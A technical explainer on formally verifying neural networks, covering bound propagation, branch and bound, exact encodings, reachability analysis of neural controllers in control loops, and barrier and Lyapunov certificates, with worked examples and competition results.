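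A linear program over the triangles also returns 3 in the example. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the bounds $l$ and $u$ are fixed, optimal slopes can at best match the linear program. In a deeper network, the optimised method can give a tighter bound than the linear program, which treats $l$ and $u$ as given, because it can also adjust the slopes used to compute them at the same time.

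The remaining looseness comes from relaxing each neuron separately. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the triangles allow both ReLUs to output 1.5, while the true outputs are both 1. The inequality $y \le x_1 + 1$ holds for every input and would settle the property immediately, but it constrains the two neurons jointly, so it is not part of either neuron's triangle. Some verifiers look for joint inequalities of this kind, and others split the problem into cases.

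### Branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a bound, splits the problem in two if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each part. If $z_1$ is the input to a neuron's ReLU, splitting at $z_1 = 0$ makes that ReLU linear in each part.

- If $z_1 < 0$, its ReLU outputs 0, so $y = \text{ReLU}(z_2) \le 2$. This case is proved.
- If $z_1 \ge 0$, its ReLU outputs $z_1$. The relaxation of the other neuron gives $y \le z_1 + (z_2 + 2)/2 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which can still be as large as 3.

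The verifier therefore splits the undecided case again, at $z_2 = 0$. For $z_2 < 0$ the output is $x_1 + x_2$, and for $z_2 \ge 0$ it is $2x_1$. Both are at most 2, so the verifier has proved the property using three cases in total.

Exact star sets needed four pieces for the same network. The saving grows with network size because a verifier can settle a case while most neurons are still undecided. It also depends on which neurons the verifier splits. A common rule uses the current bound to estimate how much each split would help. Filtered smart branching, a more careful rule, computes bounds for the best few candidates before choosing one.

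A verifier can also split the range of an input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that multiplies each input's coefficient in the bound by the width of its range and splits the input with the largest product. The first bound in the example was $x_1 + 2$, so the rule splits $x_1$ rather than $x_2$. The new bound is 4/3 for $x_1$ between −1 and 0, and 8/3 for $x_1$ between 0 and 1, which is still slightly too large. Halving the range from 0 to 1 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so this method also ends with three cases.

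Splitting input ranges works well for a controller with only a few inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of one changes almost nothing, so verifiers split neurons instead for image networks.

### Making the bounds respect the split

Assuming $z_1 \ge 0$ also rules out every input with $x_1 + x_2 < 0$. Plain CROWN replaces the ReLU with $z_1$ but still searches the whole square of inputs for the worst case. This did not hurt the upper bound on $y$, but it makes the lower bound too loose. If both neurons are on, $y = 2x_1$, and the minimum over the whole square is −2. The correct minimum is 0, because $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ together imply $x_1 \ge 0$. CROWN cannot improve on −2 by splitting further, because no neuron is left to split.

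β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, brings the assumptions back as penalty terms. Wherever $z_1$ and $z_2$ are not negative, subtracting multiples of them can only lower the value, so for any $\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$

$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, the right side is 0 for every input, which is the correct bound. As with the slopes, the verifier searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and every permitted value gives a sound bound.

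The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a third neuron has the pre-activation $-x_1 - 0.5$, and the verifier reaches the case in which all three neurons are on. This case requires both $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_1 \le -0.5$, which is impossible. To compute the upper bound, the verifier adds the penalty terms. With multipliers $t$, $t$ and $2t$, they sum to $-t$, so $y \le 2 - t$ for every positive $t$. Because this bound falls without limit as $t$ grows, the case must be empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, and *Fast and Complete* had to call a linear-programming solver to check for such cases.

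Avoiding that solver matters because linear programs run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), whereas bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each. A verifier that solved a linear program for every case took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases per property and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the properties. β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, took 118 seconds on average, examined about 208,000 cases per property and ran out of time on 3 per cent.

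Another of their experiments compared the techniques on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, using 1,000 test images. CROWN alone verified 15.8 per cent of the images. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons jointly, verified 59.8 per cent, and β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 72.7 per cent. An attack put the upper limit for any verifier at 73.2 per cent, so only about five images remained undecided. About two thirds of CROWN's failures were therefore due to its bounds being too loose.

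### The older exact encodings

The first verifiers for neural networks gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be true. The formula for the example would combine the input ranges and the equations for $z_1$ and $z_2$ with

$$\big(z_i \ge 0 \wedge a_i = z_i\big) \vee \big(z_i < 0 \wedge a_i = 0\big) \;\text{ for } i = 1, 2, \qquad a_1 + a_2 > 2.5,$$

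where $a_i$ is the output of a ReLU. As in a VNN-LIB file, the last condition describes a violation, so an unsatisfiable formula proves the property.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017 for the ACAS Xu networks, improved on this by postponing the split of each ReLU into its two cases. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It first satisfies the linear equations while letting $a_i$ differ from $\text{ReLU}(z_i)$, then repairs the mismatched pairs one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only if it keeps needing repairs. Even so, Reluplex took 28,454 seconds on the test of property 3, while the exact star method took 1,371. Its successor, Marabou, also uses bound propagation.

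Mixed-integer programming, the other early approach, gives each unstable neuron a switch $\delta$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Solvers for such problems begin by allowing $\delta$ to take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $\delta$ from the two upper bounds then gives $a \le u(z - l)/(u - l)$, which is the upper line of the relaxation. In the example, the solver therefore starts from the same bound of 3 and fixes switches one by one until it reaches 2. This is also branch and bound, but the solver runs a linear program at every step.

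Clause learning, an idea from SMT solvers, has lasted better than the encoding. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) added it to a modern verifier, NeuralSAT, in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. When a case fails, the program identifies the assumptions that caused the failure and records that combination as impossible. In the example, it would assume a violation and then try $z_1 < 0$. The bound of 2 contradicts the violation, so it records that $z_1$ must be on. This gains nothing with two neurons, but with hundreds, the contradiction may depend on only three or four of the assumptions made so far, and the recorded clause then rules out the same combination everywhere else in the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes how NeuralSAT checks each set of assumptions with linear programming and relaxations like those above.

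### Which methods are complete

A single pass with intervals, zonotopes, an approximate star or CROWN is sound but incomplete. Exact stars, SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on neurons are complete for ReLU networks, provided that branch and bound can recognise empty cases. They are complete because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the splitting must end. The same holds for other activation functions made of straight segments. Tran and colleagues offer exact analysis for ReLU and for a ReLU-like function that levels off at an upper limit, but only over-approximation for sigmoid and tanh.

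Splitting input ranges gives a slightly weaker guarantee than splitting neurons. With fine enough splits it can prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may run forever on one that only just holds. Suppose the property were $y \le 2$, where 2 is the exact maximum of $y$. In a small square of side $h$ at the corner $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, one neuron is still unstable, and the relaxation gives $y \le 2 + h/2$. This bound stays above 2 however small the square becomes, so the search never finishes. Splitting the neurons proves the same property in three cases. The same limit applies to smooth activation functions, because no split makes them linear. In practice, both kinds of search usually reach a time limit before they finish.

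### What current tools combine

The table compares the methods on the example. It also gives the work for the $k$-th layer of a network with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons per layer.

| Method | What the verifier keeps | Range found for $y$ | Work per layer | Suits a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a box | 0 to 4 | about $n^2$ | yes |
| Zonotope | a symmetric polytope | −1 to 3 | up to about $kn^3$ | yes |
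| CROWN, slopes by the 2018 rule | a linear lower and upper bound | −2 to 3 | about $kn^3$ | yes |
| α-CROWN | the same, with optimised slopes | 0 to 3 | the same, for each optimisation step | yes |
| Approximate star | one polytope | 0 to 3 | a matrix product plus linear programs | poorly |
| Exact star | a union of polytopes | 0 to 2 | the same for every piece, and pieces can double at each unstable neuron | poorly |
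| β-CROWN with branch and bound | linear bounds for each case | 0 to 2 | as for α-CROWN in every case, and cases can double at each split | yes |
| SMT, mixed-integer programming | the exact constraints | 0 to 2 | no separate work per layer; exponential overall in the worst case | poorly |

No method in the table is best for every problem, and current verifiers try fast methods before slower ones. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first spends a short time looking for a counterexample, then tries one round of bound propagation, and then starts branch and bound, processing tens of thousands of cases on the GPU at once. Ladner and colleagues write that it can also split smooth functions as well as ReLUs, falls back on mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, and adds cutting planes, which are joint inequalities like $y \le x_1 + 1$. A 2025 addition discards the parts of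 a case that the current bounds have already settled. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this addition cut both the size of the search and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

PyRAT and the Technical University of Munich's CORA build on zonotopes. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for large ReLU networks. CORA splits both inputs and neurons at once and repeatedly narrows the region that could still contain unsafe inputs. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bound propagation, and its developers say it needs no tuning for each problem.

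NNV first tries random inputs, then uses increasingly precise star sets, from the relaxed star to a tighter approximation and, where possible, the exact star. These steps run on CPUs. Its one GPU method, for networks too large for the others, is statistical and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so whether an NNV result is a proof depends on which method produced it.

The tool vibecheck, new in 2026, uses nearly all the methods in the table: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in that year's competition.

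## How is safety proved when the network runs in a control loop?

The bounds in the previous section cover a single decision, but the braking controller makes 20 decisions a second. To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, a verifier has to follow every possible state of the car through all of them. The usual method, reachability analysis, repeats a short procedure:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
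2. Bound the actions the network can output for the states in this set.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the plant can be in during the next control period.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe region. If it doesn't, take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and return to step 2.

If the verifier reaches the end of the time horizon without finding an overlap, the system is safe for that long. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, which the next section covers.

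An overlap leaves the property unresolved, because it may contain only states that the plant cannot reach. A tool needs a concrete run to show a violation. Sasaki and colleagues describe how the verifier CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with sets to confirm the violation.

Step 3 also has to cover the time between decisions. A digital controller reads the state at fixed moments and holds its action until the next reading, but the plant keeps moving and could pass through an unsafe state in between. The timing can also change the verdict. In one test, a pendulum must swing into a given range within half a second. Three tools proved this requirement for the controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, while a fourth, immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found a violation. Both verdicts can be right because they concern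 different systems.

### Why the range of the action is not enough

A plant with a single state variable shows the main difficulty. In each step the state $x$ changes to $x + u$, and a network with two neurons computes the action

$$u = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Only one of the two neurons is on at a time, so $u$ is always $-0.5x$ and every step halves the state. Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1 and states of 2 or more are unsafe. After one step the state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and after ten steps it is within about 0.001 of zero. The system is safe because the state never reaches 2.

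Now suppose the verifier passes only a range from the network to the plant. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the action's exact range is −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The second step gives −2.25 to 2.25, which overlaps the unsafe region, and after ten steps the range is −57.7 to 57.7.

A more precise analysis of the network would not help, because the computed output range is already exact. The error comes from the addition, which treats the state $x$ and the action $u$ as independent. It therefore allows $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.5$, although the network outputs 0.5 only at $x = -1$.

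Linear bounds keep this link. With a lower slope of 0.5, the relaxation from the previous section gives

$$-0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.25,$$

and adding $x$ to each part gives

$$0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; x + u \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.25.$$

The next state therefore lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The set shrinks by a quarter in every step, so its radius is about 0.056 after ten steps.

The result depends on the slope. The table shows what happens for three choices:

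| Method | Range of the action | Range of the next state | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | ±0.5 | ±1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | ±1 | ±0.5 | 0.001 |
| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.001 |

A slope of 0 gives the exact range for the action, but the set of states never shrinks. A slope of 1 gives the loosest of the three ranges for the action but the exact range for the next state. A verifier that searches for good slopes should therefore look for the tightest range for the next state, even if that loosens the range for the network's output.

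### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

When the plant has several state variables, a verifier can also lose track of how they depend on each other. For example, as a cart on a spring oscillates, its position and velocity move around a circle, in suitable units. If the set of possible states starts as an upright square, an eighth of a turn leaves it standing on a corner. A verifier that describes states by upright boxes then has to replace it with a box $\sqrt2$ times as wide. After eight such steps, the true square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues blame it for much of the imprecision of early tools, which used such boxes.

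A zonotope can rotate with the set of reachable states, so it avoids this loss as long as the plant's motion is linear. Nonlinear motion and the kinks in a network bend the set, and a flat-sided shape can only enclose a bent set by including states that cannot occur. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can describe curved sets.

A Taylor model expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state $x_0$, plus a small interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out:

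$$x(t) \in p(x_0, t) + [-r, r].$$

One of the competition's test problems, for example, is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, and its equations contain the sine of the arm's angle $a$. For angles up to 0.5 radians, $\sin a$ differs from $a - a^3/6$ by less than 0.0003, so the tool can compute with the polynomial and add 0.0003 to the remainder $r$. Because each quantity stays a formula in $x_0$, terms from the state and the action can cancel, as they did above.

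The network must also become a formula of this kind. Tools have tried several ways to do it:

- CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds from CROWN with a Taylor model of the plant.
- Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the whole network by a polynomial.
- The first version of Verisig used the fact that the sigmoid function satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$. It turned the network into more equations of motion, which an existing tool for physical systems could analyse.

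Verisig's translation is elegant, but *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) points out that it adds a state variable for every neuron. Later versions of Verisig switched to Taylor models of the network.

Kochdumper and colleagues' own method uses polynomial zonotopes. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the noise symbols:

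$$x = c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\, g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1].$$

Here $c$ is the centre, $g_i$ and $h_j$ are fixed vectors, and the exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. The $\alpha_k$ can appear in many terms and represent dependencies between variables. Each $\beta_j$ appears only once and usually represents an approximation error.

The two-car problem from the earlier sections gives a simple use for this. Air drag depends on the square of the speed. If the rear car's speed is $v = 30.1 + 0.1\alpha$, then

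$$v^2 = 906.01 + 6.02\,\alpha + 0.01\,\alpha^2.$$

A polynomial zonotope stores the $0.01\alpha^2$ term exactly, while an ordinary zonotope has to replace it with a value between 0 and 0.01 that is unrelated to $\alpha$. One such replacement adds little error, but the error can build up over the car's 50 control steps.

For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, Kochdumper and colleagues propose the curve $(x+1)^2/4$, which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. If both neurons in the example use this curve, the squares cancel and the next state lies between −0.625 and 0.625. After ten steps the radius is about 0.009. This is smaller than the radius from linear bounds with slope 0.5 but not smaller than the radius from those with slope 1, so a curved approximation isn't always better than well-chosen straight lines.

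Each layer adds terms to a polynomial zonotope. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues advise simplifying the set after every layer, which loses some of the links.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) handles recurrent networks, which remember values from earlier steps, by keeping sets of pairs. Each pair contains a starting state and the state it leads to several steps later. The sets can be exact for ReLU networks because some of the noise symbols can only be −1 or 1, which records whether a neuron is on. The user can limit the number of these two-valued symbols, and the program then relaxes the neurons where doing so loses the least precision. However, the plant model is also a recurrent network, trained to imitate the physical system, so the results are exact only for that model.

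### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also split the starting set, much as it splits input ranges for a single network, and analyse the pieces in parallel.

Splitting is a poor substitute for keeping the link between state and action. In the one-variable example with separate ranges, every piece grows 50% wider in each step. The verifier would need about a thousand pieces to match the radius of 0.056 that linear bounds give after ten steps without splitting. Four state variables with a thousand pieces each would give $10^{12}$ combinations.

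Splitting the starting set works better when combined with a method that keeps the links between the controller and the plant, and those links can also guide the splitting. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes a verifier that uses the same symbols for the controller and the plant throughout the loop, and uses those symbols to decide how to split the set.

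Star sets can also compute the exact reachable states of a control loop with a linear plant and a ReLU controller, but the number of sets grows rapidly with each control step. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early tools had to merge these sets into larger ones to continue the analysis, which often caused large over-approximations.

### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe region and finds the states that lead into it. In the example, a state of 2 or more must have been at least 4 one step earlier and at least 8 two steps earlier. These sets never overlap the starting range from −1 to 1, so the system is safe.

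Calculating backward from unsafe states is useful when the range of starting states is very large, because the calculation covers only the starting states that could lead to unsafe ones. It is difficult when the controller is a neural network, because many different states can produce the same action and the verifier has to find all of them.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used a backward analysis to determine whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, which the ten properties for ACAS Xu had left open. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. A run is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each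 other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran avoided having to run the network backwards by rounding its inputs. They divided the possible states into cells, at first 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a cell receive the same advisory, so the program runs the network only once per cell. For a fixed advisory, the equations of motion over one second are linear, and the program can reverse them exactly. It starts from the collision states and computes where the aircraft were a second earlier. It keeps only the cells in which the network gives the assumed advisory, and repeats this until no cells remain or it reaches an allowed starting state.

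The collision states covered 1,267,200 pieces of this grid, and the program usually found a path from an allowed start to a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran these cases on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still nearly collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into that path.

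Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, about 17 per batch ended in a near collision, always with the controlled aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second. In encounters where the time to losing vertical separation was counting down, simulation found fewer than one failure per ten batches, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

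Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, but if a manufacturer included the rounding in its product, the proof would apply to that product under the same assumptions.

Safety proofs had been more successful for simpler, related systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The speeds of the aircraft greatly affect how hard safety is to prove. Bak and Tran mention an analysis of HorizontalCAS that took 227 processor hours even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. At the same fixed speeds, their method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

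### Meeting in the middle

When disturbances such as wind act on the system, the kind of backward set a verifier needs depends on what it is proving. To prove that the system avoids a region, the verifier must over-approximate the set so that it includes every state that might lead there. A proof that the system reaches a goal can use only states that lead there under every possible disturbance, so the verifier must under-approximate. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both kinds of set for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers.

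To compute the over-approximation, their program finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the target may be reachable. Its first relaxations are loose because they have to cover the entire operating range. It then repeats the search inside the resulting box, where the relaxations are tighter. On a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables, repeating the search made the box about 200 times smaller in volume.

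For the under-approximation, the program samples states from that box and proposes a smaller box based on the ones that reach the target. It accepts the smaller box only if an ordinary forward analysis shows that every state in it reaches the target.

The FABRIC strategy uses forward analysis for most of the time horizon and backward analysis for the rest. It proves that the system reaches its goal if the last forward set fits inside the under-approximated backward set. It proves that the system stays safe if no forward set touches the unsafe region and the last forward set also doesn't touch any backward set computed from that region.

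On a simple car model with 50 control steps, Akinwande and colleagues ran FABRIC with 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. With the largest controller they tried, FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 seconds to prove that it avoids the unsafe region, a total of 794 seconds. Forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to check both properties in a single run. FABRIC was slower on the spring and cart problem, which forward analysis solves in about three seconds or less. On the aircraft orientation problem, it was faster for the safety requirement and slower for the goal. Akinwande and colleagues chose the division between forward and backward steps by hand and leave an automatic choice to future work.

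### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods described so far pass a set from one step to the next, and errors can build up. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead assigns a value to every point on a fixed grid of states. This value is the smallest distance between the system and the unsafe region over the time horizon, starting from that point and under worst-case disturbances. A positive value means the state is safe.

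Let $l(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. In a version with separate time steps, the calculation begins at the final time with $V_T(x) = l(x)$ and works backwards:

$$V_t(x) = \min\Big(l(x),\; \min_{d}\, V_{t+1}\big(\text{next}(x, d)\big)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. In the one-variable example there is no disturbance, and $l(x) = 2 - x$. The value at $x = 1$ is 1, because the state never gets closer to the unsafe region than it is at the start. In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

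At a single grid point the state is known, so a range for the action no longer loses the link between state and action. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used α,β-CROWN to find such a range at every grid point for a network that steers a rover around an obstacle, given position and heading readings with bounded error. The region that the set-based verifier NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about 27 seconds on a GPU.

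The method's main weakness is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues used 100 values for each of the rover's three state variables, or a million points. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need $10^{24}$. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the values without a grid, but then the approximation also has to be verified. Even on a grid, the computed values contain numerical error, which a strict proof has to bound.

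### What the tools can prove in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 problems at ARCH-COMP 2026, the competition for networks in control loops. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes with linear bounds from CROWN. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Some of the results for the first three tools are:

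| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | unresolved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unresolved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unresolved |
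| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unresolved | no result | unresolved |

In the quadrotor problem, the aircraft may start up to 0.4 metres from the origin and move at up to 0.4 metres per second in each of three directions. The controller has to bring it to a height of about one metre. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking the range of each of the six varying quantities to a hundredth of its width, so its proof covers one part in $10^{12}$ of the starting set. CORA's result suggests that polynomial zonotopes suit this problem well, but the tools also differ in their programming languages and settings. CORA was the one that failed on the double pendulum.

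These times are for each tool's version of the problems. In the competition's aircraft collision problem, the pilot can choose between several accelerations at each step. The three tools that were run on it analyzed only one choice per step, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so their proofs do not cover a pilot who chooses differently.

How a controller is trained affects how easy it is to verify. In the navigation problem, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal six seconds later. The problem has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller was trained on individual states, while the robust one was trained on small sets of states, taking account of what happens to every state in a set. CORA proved the requirement for the robust controller in 2.3 seconds. For the standard one, it had to split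 the starting set repeatedly and took 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. Retraining a controller, where that is still possible, may therefore help more than switching to another verifier.

Frequent control steps make the analysis harder. In another problem, a cart has to balance a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the ten-second horizon. CORA could verify this problem only for a starting set with every range reduced to 40 per cent of its width, and CROWN-Reach left it unresolved. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the large number of steps makes the results too conservative. At each step the tool relaxes the network and simplifies the set. Both add error, and part of that error does not shrink when the step is shorter. If these errors enlarged the set by 1 per cent per step,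 it would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500. The requirement is also strict, since the cart's position and the pole's angle must both stay within 0.001 of zero during the last two seconds.

Spacecraft docking looks easier. It has four state variables and linear equations of motion, and the simulations appear safe, but no tool has solved it. The requirement limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance $r$ from the target:

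$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\, r, \qquad r = \sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. To check a linear condition, a tool only has to find how far its set of states extends in one direction. Here it must compare a speed and a distance that change together. The simplest check ignores this relationship by combining the highest speed and the shortest distance in the set, even if no single state has both.

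The starting set leaves little room for such a loss. Each position coordinate lies between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. In the worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a 2 per cent error in the speed is enough to make the proof fail before the spacecraft has moved. JuliaReach did prove the requirement with the velocity range cut in half, which raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205 metres per second.

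## How can safety be proved for an unlimited time?

The proofs in the previous section hold only up to a time horizon. The cruise control proof covers 5 seconds, but a motorway trip can last for hours. Extending the horizon doesn't solve the problem, because each control step adds error and any finite horizon leaves later steps unproved. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

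The 5-second proof can't be restarted where it ended, because it applies only when the front car starts at about 32 m/s, and after 5 seconds of slowing down the front car is no longer at that speed. To repeat the argument indefinitely, a verifier needs an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

### One step that covers all time

Take the one-variable loop from the previous section, where the network always outputs $u = -0.5x$, and add a disturbance $d$, such as a gust of wind:

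$$x \to x + u + d, \qquad |d| \le 0.2.$$

The state again starts between −1 and 1, and states of 2 or more are unsafe. Linear bounds with a lower slope of 0.5 put $x + u$ between −0.75 and 0.75. The disturbance widens this range to between −0.95 and 0.95, which is still inside the starting range. So any state between −1 and 1 is still between −1 and 1 one step later, and by induction it stays there forever. The verifier therefore only has to analyse a single step to prove that the system is always safe.

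Treating state and action as independent gives a next state between −1.7 and 1.7, so this proof fails. It fails for every other interval too, because if the state starts between $-r$ and $r$, this method gives a next-state radius of $1.5r + 0.2$, which is always more than $r$. Linear bounds give $0.75r + 0.2$, which is at most $r$ when $r \ge 0.8$. The exact radius is $0.5r + 0.2$, so every interval with $r \ge 0.4$ is invariant. When $r$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the linear bounds are too loose to prove this without splitting the problem into cases.

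### Barrier certificates

With several state variables, the invariant usually has a curved boundary, and a function $B$ can describe it by being non-negative inside and negative outside. Such a function is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions. In discrete time, they are:

1. $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state $x$.
2. $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state $x$.
3. If $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(\text{next}(x, d)) \ge 0$ for every allowed disturbance $d$.

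In the example, $B(x) = 1 - x^2$ works. It is non-negative on the starting range and at most −3 on the unsafe states. The next state is always within 0.95 of zero, so $B$ is at least 0.0975 after each step.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition uses the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. If $\dot x = f(x)$ describes the motion of the closed loop, the condition is

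$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) \ge -\alpha B(x) \quad \text{wherever } B(x) \ge 0,$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. On the boundary, where $B = 0$, the value of $B$ must not be falling. Further inside it may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

The spare distance in the braking example, $d - v^2/(2 \times 7.93)$, is a certificate of this kind. It stays constant while the car brakes fully. It is also a control barrier function, meaning that in every state of the invariant at least one available action satisfies the condition. This shows that a safe action exists, but the neural controller might not choose one.

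To check a control barrier function, a verifier has to find the best action in every state. Li and colleagues note that for many plants the condition is linear in the action, so the best action is always at a corner of the allowed range. For the brake, the verifier would need to try only 0 and 1.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate shows that the system stays out of trouble, but not that it gets anywhere. A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that the system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ in each step:

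$$V(\text{next}(x)) - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

Without the disturbance, $V(x) = |x|$ halves at every step of the example, so $\kappa = 0.5$. If the condition holds throughout the set where $V \le \rho$, that set is also an invariant, because $V$ can only fall.

The condition fails with the disturbance, because a gust can move the state from 0 to 0.2, which raises $V$. Li and colleagues give a weaker condition that lets the disturbance add a bounded amount to $V$ in each step. If that amount is at most $\nu$, the set where $V \le \rho$ is invariant for any $\rho \ge \nu/\kappa$. In the example, $\nu/\kappa = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which is the radius of the smallest invariant interval found above.

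The network verifier α,β-CROWN accepts a box of inputs, but the set where $V < \rho$ is usually curved. Requiring $V$ to decrease throughout a box around that set is often too strict, even when $V$ is a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove that, for every state $x$ in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, so the state is outside the set, or $V$ decreases as required and the next state is still in the box.

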